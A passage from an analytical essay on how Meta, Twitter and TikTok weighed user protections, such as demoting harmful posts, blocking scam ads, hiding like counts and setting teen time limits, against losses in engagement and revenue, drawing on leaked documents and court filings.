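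Users gained very little that Facebook could measure. Cunningham and colleagues summarise several leaked studies. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. In another holdout test that year, the change increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Facebook also asked large samples whether they were satisfied with their feed, whether it was relevant and whether it showed them people who were important to them. The differences were barely significant or not significant. The result for the last question is the most surprising, because the purpose of MSI was to bring people closer to friends and family.

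The well-being survey doesn't rule out a small benefit. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook freed an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, freeing two minutes a day would raise it by 0.003. A survey of 100,000 people, split evenly between two groups, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 but nothing much smaller. But MSI was also supposed to improve the time people still spent on Facebook, and any such improvement was too small to show up in a very large survey.

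Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many felt the quality of their feeds had declined after the change. Users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and such posts were more trustworthy. A memo described this as a benefit of the new ranking, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the ranking's preference for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

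The holdout may also have missed part of the harm, because people in it still saw posts that parties and publishers had written to suit the new ranking. If posts became angrier across Facebook, both groups would have been worse off, and comparing them would have shown no difference.

### The return of video

Time spent on Facebook stayed down at first. The research firm eMarketer estimated that American adults spent three fewer minutes a day on it in 2018, and expected the figure to fall by another minute, to 37, by 2020. According to AFP's *Facebook use eroding in US as social media under pressure* (2019), an eMarketer analyst attributed the loss partly to Facebook demoting clickbait posts and videos and partly to younger adults leaving. Time on Instagram was slowly rising, so the company may have kept some of the minutes that Facebook lost.

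Under pressure from TikTok, Meta then brought recommended video back. It added Reels, short videos that software chooses for each user from accounts they don't follow, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent most of their Facebook time watching videos, and only 17% of their Facebook time on content from friends. These figures come from *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg's ruling in the monopoly case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

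Meta had strong evidence that Reels would hold people's attention. When it withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram, users who had the feature spent 48% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. An equivalent experiment on Facebook had similar results. The 5% of time that Facebook gave up in 2017 is small by comparison. Reels also carried fewer ads than the rest of the feed, so moving people to it reduced Meta's revenue in the short term. Passive video's low earnings had made it cheaper to cut in 2017, but Meta still promoted it once users could watch it elsewhere.

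Meta argued in court that its users preferred this. Facebook had tried showing some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and Judge Boasberg found that time spent was "virtually unchanged" in both cases. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, testified that people who got more friend content visited less. The reporter Lauren Feiner described testimony about an experiment from a 2021 presentation that had led people to share more original posts, but they also spent less time on Facebook, opened it fewer times a day and had a lower MSI score. This may be the same experiment Boasberg described, since he could reasonably have called a very small fall in time virtually no change. If it was a different one, the evidence that friend content reduces time spent is weaker than Alison's remark suggests.

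On Instagram, by contrast, experiments that boosted content from friends and family increased time spent, interaction and posting, according to an internal document quoted in the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025). The quotation is a fragment chosen by the FTC, which lost the case, and it includes no figures. Still, it is a reason not to treat the Facebook result as a general rule about what people want.

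Boasberg concluded that users' behaviour contradicted what they told surveys, where they often asked for more posts from friends. But time spent is a poor test of what people want, since they sometimes regret the time they chose to spend. If time spent really didn't change, the 20% result also implies that Facebook could have given people somewhat more of what they asked for while losing almost no time spent, a point Meta had no reason to stress. Facebook could not have gone very far, because people had moved much of their sharing to private messages, and Instagram's staff wrote that they were "running out of" posts from friends and family to show.

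In 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that public content was starting to crowd out the personal connections people valued most. The FTC's monopoly case against Meta was before an appeals court in August 2026. Meta said in its brief that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's feed, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (2026).

### How much Facebook gave up

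If the lost minutes had earned the average amount, a 5% cut in time spent would have cost Facebook about $670 million in advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2017. The true figure was almost certainly lower, because that calculation includes Instagram's revenue and the minutes Facebook gave up earned the least. Sandberg said the effect of the meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative".

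Some publishers lost proportionally much more. According to Comscore, traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018. Topix, a site known for its local forums, lost 53%, and its former chief executive said Facebook had been its main source of visitors. These falls may have had other causes too, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses.

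The cut in viral video was probably real restraint, though the sacrifice was modest. Facebook gave up minutes and accepted some risk to its daily user numbers in its most valuable market, and the change lasted about three years before Reels reversed much of it. The meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking looks more like a business decision, since it gave up minutes to gain comments and daily users, which Facebook needed more, much as YouTube had given up clicks to gain watch time in 2012. Facebook faced a harder test after its researchers traced some of the anger to MSI itself. In April 2020 Zuckerberg declined to extend one of their remedies beyond civic and health posts and a few countries if it would materially lower the MSI score.

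## Limits inside Meta on what protective changes could cost

Zuckerberg made a remedy for angry reshares depend on how much it would reduce MSI, and the same kind of limit shaped many protective changes at Meta. A team builds a change and runs a launch test, and analysts then work out how much harmful material the change removed and how much it reduced visits, interactions or revenue. If managers accept those reductions, the company releases the change. Otherwise the team may weaken it and test it again, restrict it to certain topics or countries, or keep it for emergencies.

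### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. This was especially true of the top 1–2% of posts by reach, according to an internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook's engineers trained software to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower.

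*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the tests that followed, using a summary from Facebook's internal network. The first version reduced the objectionable material people saw, and the team wrote that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", or visits to Facebook. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts, each less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

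Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell in the first test or how much protection the team gave up in the second. There is no sign of a written threshold, though the tolerated loss seems to have been close to zero. The team said it changed course because sessions fell, so perhaps no executive ever had to reject the stronger version.

Product teams had reason to watch sessions. In a written question in Meta (2021), Senator Chris Coons cites testimony by Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, that Facebook no longer judged teams by time spent but still used sessions and growth in weekly users. Harris also said that Facebook had abandoned a brief experiment with goals for social impact. A fall in sessions is more worrying for a company than a fall in minutes, because each session is a decision to come back. But Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality rules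 showed that a short test can't establish whether users are leaving for good.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, since a limit on lost engagement is only one of several conditions a change has to meet.

### The condition on reshares

The proposal Zuckerberg limited in April 2020 concerned "downstream MSI", the boost for posts likely to do well further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects.

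In a memo to colleagues afterwards, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She reported that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is her summary, not a record of Zuckerberg's words, but she had good reason to be accurate because her colleagues had to act on it. She gave no figure for what would count as a "material" tradeoff.

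The condition was hard to meet because MSI gave points for reshares and comments, including those a remedy was supposed to reduce. A remedy that slowed the spread of reshared posts would tend to lower the score even if every lost comment had been an insult.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts also left gaps, because the software that identified such posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, according to Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document. The team therefore planned a month-long test of removing the downstream prediction from all posts in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would compare this with slowing down fast-moving reshares and with demoting posts that had already passed through several people. The team would measure the effects on inflammatory posts, misinformation, MSI and sessions. It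 intended to use these changes only in crises.

Proposals expected to have little effect on engagement weren't guaranteed approval either. In April 2020, apparently at the same meeting, Zuckerberg heard a proposal to demote pages that built large audiences by copying viral posts. According to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, these pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation posted by pages but only 19% of all page views. Employees expected no loss of sessions or likes, though some researchers thought MSI might fall. After Zuckerberg's feedback, they prioritised projects with a "clearer integrity impact" over this one. Zuckerberg approved other ideas the team presented. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said researchers did pursue the proposal but found no significant effect at first.

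Facebook could also reject a change because of whom it affected. According to an internal memo, public policy staff usually reviewed major ranking changes and often blocked those that hurt politically sensitive figures. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed a tool for notifying users who had interacted with false news, because it would mostly notify people who shared stories from right-wing sites, but Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped. The Wall Street Journal (2020) reported that Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, had objected to earlier efforts to make conversations more civil as "paternalistic". His objection is at least partly about users' interests, and it applies regardless of a change's effect on engagement.

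### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

In the days after the November 2020 US presidential election, false stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on Facebook. The company had spent months preparing "break glass" measures for a contested result. Zuckerberg agreed to use one that gave more weight in ranking to a secret score for the quality of each publisher's journalism. This made CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* more visible than before, and reduced the visibility of highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats.

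Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen replied that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent, while John Hegeman, who ran the feed, said the company would learn from them. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook rolled back many of its dozens of election measures before Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

It isn't clear that a limit on lost engagement caused the rollback. Roose and colleagues reported that nobody knew how a permanent change would affect time spent, and that some people at Facebook also feared a political backlash. The benefit is uncertain too. A study of 1.3 million American desktop users found that the quality score reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from one month to the next. Facebook used the extra weight only briefly, so this result isn't a fair test of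 a permanent version.

### Political content, demoted and restored

After the attack, Facebook went further with political posts than Zuckerberg had been willing to go across the whole feed. During 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. In the earlier made-up example, predicted comments supplied 0.60 of the insulting article's score of 0.78. If Facebook classed the article as political, it would now score 0.18 and rank below the holiday photo, which scored 0.35.

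*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to February 2025, and users' 7.9 billion reactions to them. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by about 78%, although the outlets did not post less. Reactions to 21 other pages, such as shops, sports leagues and film companies, rose by 78%. The researchers also ruled out a shrinking user base and a general loss of interest in news as explanations.

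Reactions are only a proxy for how often people saw the posts, and the 2021 change was one of several in those years. The comparison pages were also not fully independent, since a feed with less news has more room for posts about football. The gap between the two groups therefore overstates the direct effect on news. But the fall in reactions to news was far larger than anything the researchers found after the 2018 and 2020 changes, and Facebook's ranking is the best explanation.

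Users had some reason to welcome Facebook's decision to show less politics. Its surveys had encouraged the change, and internal research published by Gizmodo proposed ways to ease users' negative feelings about political posts. In a 2022 experiment on Twitter, people wanted political tweets somewhat less than other tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. On Facebook, low-quality news sources lost the most visibility, but reliable outlets lost some too, and Allcott and colleagues found that people who leave Facebook know less about the news. Less political content may not have made users less divided either. Feed experiments researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 campaign changed people's behaviour but not their measured polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press.

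The company's reputation was also at risk. Hagey and Horwitz link the 2021 change to the surveys and to criticism of how election protesters had used Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of ranking by engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook's researchers had been describing those drawbacks since at least 2019.

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop its independent fact-checkers in the United States (Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal*, 2025). Meta also stopped demoting political content. The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy* argued that the company was appeasing Trump and cited reports that many employees felt blindsided. Reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality outlets, though the data end about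 five weeks after the announcement.

Surveys of users can explain why Facebook began demoting politics, but not why it stopped so suddenly. Political pressure fits the timing of both decisions better. That doesn't mean the demotion was bad for users, but because Meta adopted it under pressure from one political side, it was easy to drop under pressure from the other. There is no public figure for how much engagement Meta lost by demoting politics.

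### The 0.15% limit on fighting scams

The most precise limit in the record concerns revenue rather than engagement. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager overseeing the work wrote. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit.

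Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's words suggest that staff were supposed to treat it as one, but Meta's other plans partly support Stone's answer. In 2024 Meta estimated that 10.1% of its revenue came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. Executives aimed to cut that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, which is nearly 19 times the supposed limit.

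Both figures could still be right. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, so when Meta blocks a scam ad it can sell the space to the next bidder and lose only the difference in price. A team allowed to lose $135 million in revenue could therefore block scam ads worth far more than that. Lawfare overlooks this when it argues that a company willing to give up $135 million to tackle a $16 billion problem will still have a $16 billion problem. It also compares six months of losses with a full year of revenue. Even so, the allowance was small compared with the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from just the scam ads it thought carried a higher legal risk.

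The claims have grown stronger in court. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta forbade the team to exceed the limit, and omits Stone's denial from that paragraph. It describes the $16 billion as projected profits from scam ads, but Reuters had reported it as revenue from ads for both scams and banned goods. It also alleges that the same "guardrails" applied to staff working on young people's safety, who handled questions such as whether to make teenagers' accounts private. The paragraph making this claim cites no document, so it is much weaker evidence than the 0.15% figure.

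Rhode Island filed a similar suit in October 2026. It also draws on the Reuters reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*), so the two suits don't independently confirm the limit. In another scam-ads case, Meta argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*). That defence doesn't address how much Meta was willing to lose.

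### Which protections get through

Some limit on cost is reasonable. A company that tests thousands of changes can't let every team give up as much revenue as it likes, and a team whose only goal was to block fraud would block many honest advertisers too. A limit also lets a team lose some money without asking each time. But it affects which protections users get.

Suppose a company rejects any change that reduces sessions by more than 0.05%. Its safety team has ten small ideas that would each remove 3% of the remaining harmful views and reduce sessions by 0.04%. The team also has one large idea that would remove 40% of harmful views and reduce sessions by 0.3%.

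| Changes released | Harmful views removed | Sessions lost |
|---|---|---|
| The ten small ones | 26% | 0.4% |
| The large one | 40% | 0.3% |

The company releases the ten small changes and rejects the large one, so it loses more sessions and protects users less. A limit on the total loss would prevent this mistake if it were high enough. With a limit of 0.3%, the team could choose the large change, but with a limit of 0.15%, it could release only three of the small ones, which would remove about 9% of harmful views.

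Meta's handling of scams fits this pattern. One of its main measures was to charge suspected fraudsters more for ads, and it banned them only if it was at least 95% certain of the fraud. It sold fewer scam ads as a result, but the higher prices offset part of the lost revenue. Stone said tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue. In May 2025 staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from banned ads in a month. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind most of the accounts, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

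A more expensive effort didn't last. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. With $18 billion in annual Chinese sales, that cut was worth about $1.8 billion a year, before counting any replacement ads. After what a document called "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

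The most expensive option was to check every advertiser's identity, which Meta's staff believed would reduce scams. They estimated it would cost about $2 billion to set up and could cut Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%, or 32 times the 0.15% limit. According to the documents, Meta decided to do this only where the law required it. Stone denied that the company was trying to stall regulation and said other tools were more effective.

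Taiwan did require it, and said it would fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit there, and the company hurried to comply before the deadline. It recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads more often in other countries. A document from March 2025 noted that this would shift the harm to those countries.

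## Hidden like counts, sharing prompts and time limits

A company can lose less engagement, without weakening a protection, by making it optional. A change to ranking affects everyone who opens the feed, but an interface change, such as hiding like counts or interrupting long sessions, can come with a setting to turn it on or off. Most people leave such settings alone, so the default determines how many users get the protection and how much engagement the company gives up.

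### Instagram's Project Daisy

In July 2019 Instagram began testing hiding like counts on other people's posts, according to Tubefilter (2021). Users could still see the counts on their own posts. Meta called the test Project Daisy internally. The fullest account of it is *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which draws on the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to Congress and the press in 2021.

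Instagram had some reason to think that visible counts made people anxious. In its earlier research, 37% of teenagers said they abandoned a post partly because it wouldn't get enough likes or comments. Of the teenagers who abandoned posts, 70% had felt anxious or stressed when deciding whether to publish.

For six weeks in November and December 2019, Instagram hid like counts from 12% of its monthly users worldwide. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. These users saw about as many ads as everyone else but clicked on roughly 0.9% fewer. They also opened the app less often and spent less time on it. Teenagers gave fewer likes and comments, but Instagram found no statistically significant fall in their visits or time spent. A small fall would have been harder to detect among teenagers because they are a minority of users.

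Interviews suggest why hiding like counts might reduce use. People use the counts to find posts worth their time, and found popular posts harder to spot without them. One person said they would normally scroll past a meme, but might stop and read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. Another was delighted that nobody else would know when a post had flopped.

Hiding like counts had real but narrow benefits. People in the test cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their own with others'. In a survey of about 100,000 people in spring 2020, hiding the counts reduced by 2% negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts). Meta saw no change in general well-being, though a 2% fall in one unpleasant feeling would probably be too small to affect such a broad measure. Jeff Horwitz wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the change "didn't improve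 life for teens", as quoted by Screenagers, a website about children and screens.

Meta also tested hiding like counts on Facebook, but only in Australia. Revenue there fell by an estimated 0.23%, give or take 2.29 points, which is too imprecise to detect a loss like Instagram's. Teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had hardly worried about likes before the test. Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and staff recommended dropping the project because likes were "not a top concern for people". Meta could have hidden the counts only for teenagers, which would have kept most of the benefit and put far less revenue at risk.

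### From launch plan to optional setting

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended releasing Daisy on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call". They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" in favour of release. The documents also describe the project as a way to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing", and the launch plan included making sure that Facebook as a whole got the credit. Meta therefore expected its reputation to benefit in return for the lost revenue, though its concern for teenagers may also have been sincere.

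Instagram planned to launch Daisy on 3 March 2020 but missed that date. A later document gave the options of launching it with some adjustments and more research, or blocking the launch because Daisy had failed to meet commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that was off by default.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see them to "track what's popular". In *Are you ‘frenvious’ on Instagram?*, Abril (2021) took this to mean that no single version suited everyone. The interviews support Mosseri's account, but it only explains why Instagram offered a choice, not why it left counts visible by default. Instagram could have hidden the counts and let people who missed them turn them back on.

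The artist Ben Grosser was more suspicious. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he pointed out that Instagram spread the controls across the app, made them hard to switch on and off, and left comment, view and follower counts in place. He argued that a company would design a test this way if it wanted to conclude that hiding likes changes little. The remaining counts may well have weakened the effect, because users could compare those instead. But Grosser's argument fits the released version better than the 2019 experiment, in which Instagram hid like counts by default and measured a loss.

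No public document shows that revenue determined the decision. A former employee quoted in the Shorenstein paper said that nothing with Daisy's implications for ad revenue would pass without approval from senior executives, "namely Mark". The quote indicates who probably made the decision, but not why.

### What the default is worth

According to figures attributed to Meta, 0.72% of users hide like counts when they have to opt in, while 35% leave them hidden when Instagram hides them by default. If these figures are right, hiding like counts by default increases the number of people with hidden counts almost fifty-fold.

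We can combine them with the 2019 results to roughly estimate each version's loss and benefit. This assumes that people who hide the counts are otherwise average, and that both the loss and the benefit are proportional to their number.

| Version | Users with hidden counts | Loss per $1 billion of revenue | Fall in negative comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden for everyone | 100% | $10 million | 2% |
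| Hidden by default, users can opt out | 35% | $3.5 million | 0.7% |
| Visible by default, users can opt in | 0.72% | $72,000 | 0.01% |

Hiding like counts for everyone would have been modest restraint. Instagram gave up practically nothing with the version it released, which, on these assumptions, barely helped the average user.

The assumptions may understate the benefit of the opt-in version. The teenagers who suffer most from comparison may also be the most likely to look for the setting, in which case a small number of users could account for much of the benefit. But according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, who is suing TikTok, the company's own data show that young users rarely change their default settings. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that few people use the feed controls that platforms offer.

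The 35% is also evidence against hiding likes from everyone, since it means that about two-thirds of users turned the counts back on, apparently because they wanted them. About another third of users keep whatever setting Instagram gives them, and only 0.72% will look for the setting to hide the counts. Instagram has no neutral option for the people who keep the default, because it makes the decision for them whichever default it chooses.

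TikTok, Instagram's main rival for teenagers, kept displaying likes, comments and views on each video. According to a complaint by the Hawaii Attorney General (2025), TikTok acknowledged in an internal document that celebrating these counts could leave people without them feeling "self-conscious, jealous, and bitter".

### Twitter's extra step before sharing

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter added a default step for everyone who retweeted, or shared a post with their followers. Pressing the retweet button now opened a box inviting the user to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Users could still leave the box empty and share the post as before. Twitter hoped people would think about why they were sharing something and add their own thoughts.

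Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported 23% fewer retweets and 26% more quote tweets with the prompt in place, a 20% drop in sharing overall. For all three figures to be right, retweets must have made up about 94% of sharing beforehand. So for every 100 shares there would have been without it, the prompt removed about 22 retweets and added fewer than two quote tweets.

Twitter didn't describe a control group, and people share differently around an election, so the prompt's true effect could have been somewhat larger or smaller. Twitter also didn't report how time spent or revenue changed. Still, it accepted a larger fall in something its users did every day than any other company discussed so far, using a prompt that people could ignore.

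It is less clear that the lost shares made users better off. Twitter wrote in November that the prompt had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing overall. An overall reduction would slow accurate news just as much, and Twitter gave no figure showing whether sharing of false posts fell more than sharing of other posts. Most of the extra quote tweets added little: 45% contained a single word, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Liang (2023) used the change as a natural experiment and found that people took longer before quoting a post, but their comments were no more analytical.

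Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December 2020, after about two months, because it hadn't produced the thoughtful comments it was meant to encourage. That was a fair reason. But a month earlier the company had counted the fall in sharing as a benefit, and when it withdrew the prompt, it didn't explain why it no longer valued that effect.

Twitter had already ended two other election measures in November. In the first, it had stopped using likes from a user's contacts as a reason to recommend posts, and it found no significant effect on misinformation. In the second, it had shown trending topics only after staff added a description, and reports of bad content fell significantly. Twitter ended the second measure despite this benefit because it left too few topics to make the page relevant to people's interests.

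Twitter kept its labels and warnings on misleading posts. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reported that people quoted labelled posts 29% less, and that Twitter attributed the drop to a warning shown when they tried to share one. Because this prompt affected only posts that Twitter had judged misleading, it reduced activity much less than a prompt on every retweet, and did so where the case for reducing it was strongest.

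### TikTok's 60 minutes

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. Unlike Instagram's hidden likes, the limit was on by default. But teenagers could keep watching after the hour was up by entering a passcode, and they could also raise the limit to two hours or turn it off.

TikTok tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) published these figures from a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. The state had blacked them out, but Kentucky Public Radio reporters recovered them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint. Hawaii's public complaint describes the same experiment, with the minutes blacked out.

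Average viewing time fell by 1.4%. An enforced one-hour limit for every teenager would have cut the average by at least 48.5 minutes, to 60 minutes or less. The prompt achieved at most about 3% of that reduction.

Documents quoted in court suggest that TikTok wasn't trying for a large effect. WKYU (2024) reported that the first of the company's three measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Less screen time was not among them, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, but Kentucky alleges that it did not do so when use hardly fell.

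In a chat message quoted in the complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2024), a TikTok employee wrote about the screen-time features, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The goal, according to the message, was to make users more satisfied and so eventually contribute to daily users and retention. Facebook sent fewer notifications for the same reason, and there is nothing sinister about it. But it is a poor basis for a time limit, and parents who heard that TikTok had set one would have expected a different goal.

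One document is more favourable to TikTok than the states suggest. It shows that Zhu Wenjia, TikTok's head of research and development, was willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent for screen-time features aimed at minors and excessive users, provided retention did not fall. For a teenager watching 108.5 minutes a day, 5% is more than five minutes. That is a larger loss than Facebook accepted for demoting posts that were "bad for the world".

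The feature was a dashboard that showed people how long they had spent on the app. According to the same document, staff expected no significant loss from it because it was "only improving awareness" and "not an intervention", so the permission to lose 5% meant little. The dashboard had no effect on minors' use. TikTok said this was because minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time". If so, the passcode prompt was unlikely to work either, because it relied on the same self-control.

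### Reminders to take a break

After a long session, TikTok also shows videos that urge people to stop. Shou Chew, its chief executive, described them in a talk in April 2023 as proof that the company did not aim to maximise time spent, and said they appeared sooner late at night. In a recording quoted by the Hawaii Attorney General, an executive called the videos "a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". Another reminder was for people who had spent more than 100 minutes in the app, but Kentucky complains that it appeared only the next time they opened TikTok, so it could not interrupt the long session.

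The Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) made similar claims in August 2026, alleging that TikTok promoted its time-management tools while knowing they had a negligible effect. These suits cite many of the same internal documents, so they amount to one body of evidence that several states interpret the same way. In February 2026 the Scott Circuit Court (2026) in Kentucky let that state's case proceed, but this doesn't establish that its claims are true.

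TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek replied that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said the company had voluntarily introduced default time limits and other safety features. In 2025 TikTok said it had more than 70 tools and settings for safety and well-being, including a guided meditation for teenagers who scroll late at night, according to PetaPixel's *Newly Unsealed Videos Shows TikTok Staff Worrying That App Keeps Young Users* (2025). The number of tools is weak evidence, because a company can add settings that nobody uses. Evidence that the meditation got teenagers to bed earlier would be far more persuasive.

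### Recognising a change that costs nothing

A change can benefit users without reducing engagement, as Instagram's cut in digest notifications did. Hiding like counts was meant to make users compare themselves less with others, which might in principle also have happened without reducing use. But a time limit can only help by reducing time spent, so it has failed if time spent doesn't fall.

A company's plans before a launch often reveal more than the result. A team that wants to solve a problem will normally decide both how much improvement it needs and how much engagement it is willing to lose. In the documents the states quote, TikTok set a limit on how far teenagers' time on the app could fall, but no minimum reduction. Instagram at least surveyed people about comparing themselves with others, and Twitter checked the quality of the comments, so both could discover that their changes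 had achieved less than they hoped.

How long a protection lasts without further action by the user also matters. In 2023 TikTok added a "Refresh" button for people who were tired of their recommendations or stuck in a stream of harmful ones, and advertised it as a fresh start. A planning document said that a full reset would "go a long way to addressing policy makers' concerns". According to the Hawaii Attorney General, the reset lasts for only 200 videos, after which the software goes back to using the person's old history. At eight seconds each, about the minimum for TikTok videos, 200 videos take less than half an hour. With a permanent reset, TikTok would have lost what it had learned about that user, and the user would probably have spent less time on the app.

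TikTok's screen-time tools were several screens deep in the settings. Some of the company's staff argued in an internal document that if TikTok really considered screen time important, it should make the tools easier to find.

TikTok's restriction on late notifications is a better example of a protection that works by default, because teenagers don't have to find a setting or resist a prompt to benefit from it. Since August 2021, TikTok has sent no push notifications after 9 p.m. to users who give their age as 13 to 15, or after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17. TikTok probably lost some visits as a result, since it chose the timing and number of its notifications to maximise daily users and retention, but there is no public figure for the loss. Even with the restriction, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 were on TikTok at some point between midnight and 5 a.m. in 2022.

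## Restricting minors at Instagram, Roblox and Character.AI

TikTok gave up some late visits when it stopped notifying teenagers at night, but it probably lost few users. A company that limits whom teenagers can talk to, or what they can do, may lose some of them altogether. Instagram delayed making teenagers' accounts private after its growth team warned about the effect on use. Roblox, a gaming service whose users are mostly minors, has required an age check for chat since January 2026 and has kept the rule even after cutting its sales forecast by 11%. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025.

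### The growth team's warning at Instagram

In 2019 Meta's researchers recommended making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, partly to spare them unwanted sexual messages. The owner of a private account has to approve each follower. The company's leaders asked the growth team how this would affect growth and engagement, and the answer was that it would "likely smash engagement, DAP, MAP, etc." (DAP and MAP are Meta's counts of the people who use its apps each day and each month.) Meta postponed the change. These details come from the school districts' brief, as quoted in After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an opinion piece that is very hostile to Meta but gives page numbers for its quotations.

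The growth team's fear was plausible. Strangers can't see what a teenager with a private account posts, so the teenager gains followers more slowly and gets fewer likes and comments. That means fewer notifications to bring the teenager back to the app. New users would probably be affected most, because they have few friends on Instagram.

By 2020 the researchers had a more detailed proposal called "Smart Defaults". The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year with "a true private-by-default" setting. The brief cites an estimate that the setting would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Meta shelved the proposal.

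If both estimates were right, Instagram would have prevented nearly two billion unwanted interactions a year, or about 1,300 for every teenager it expected to lose. An unwanted interaction could be anything from a tiresome message to an adult trying to groom a child, so the total doesn't show how much serious harm Meta could have prevented. Both numbers are forecasts, but Meta could have measured the loss by trying the default on a random group of new teenage users for six months.

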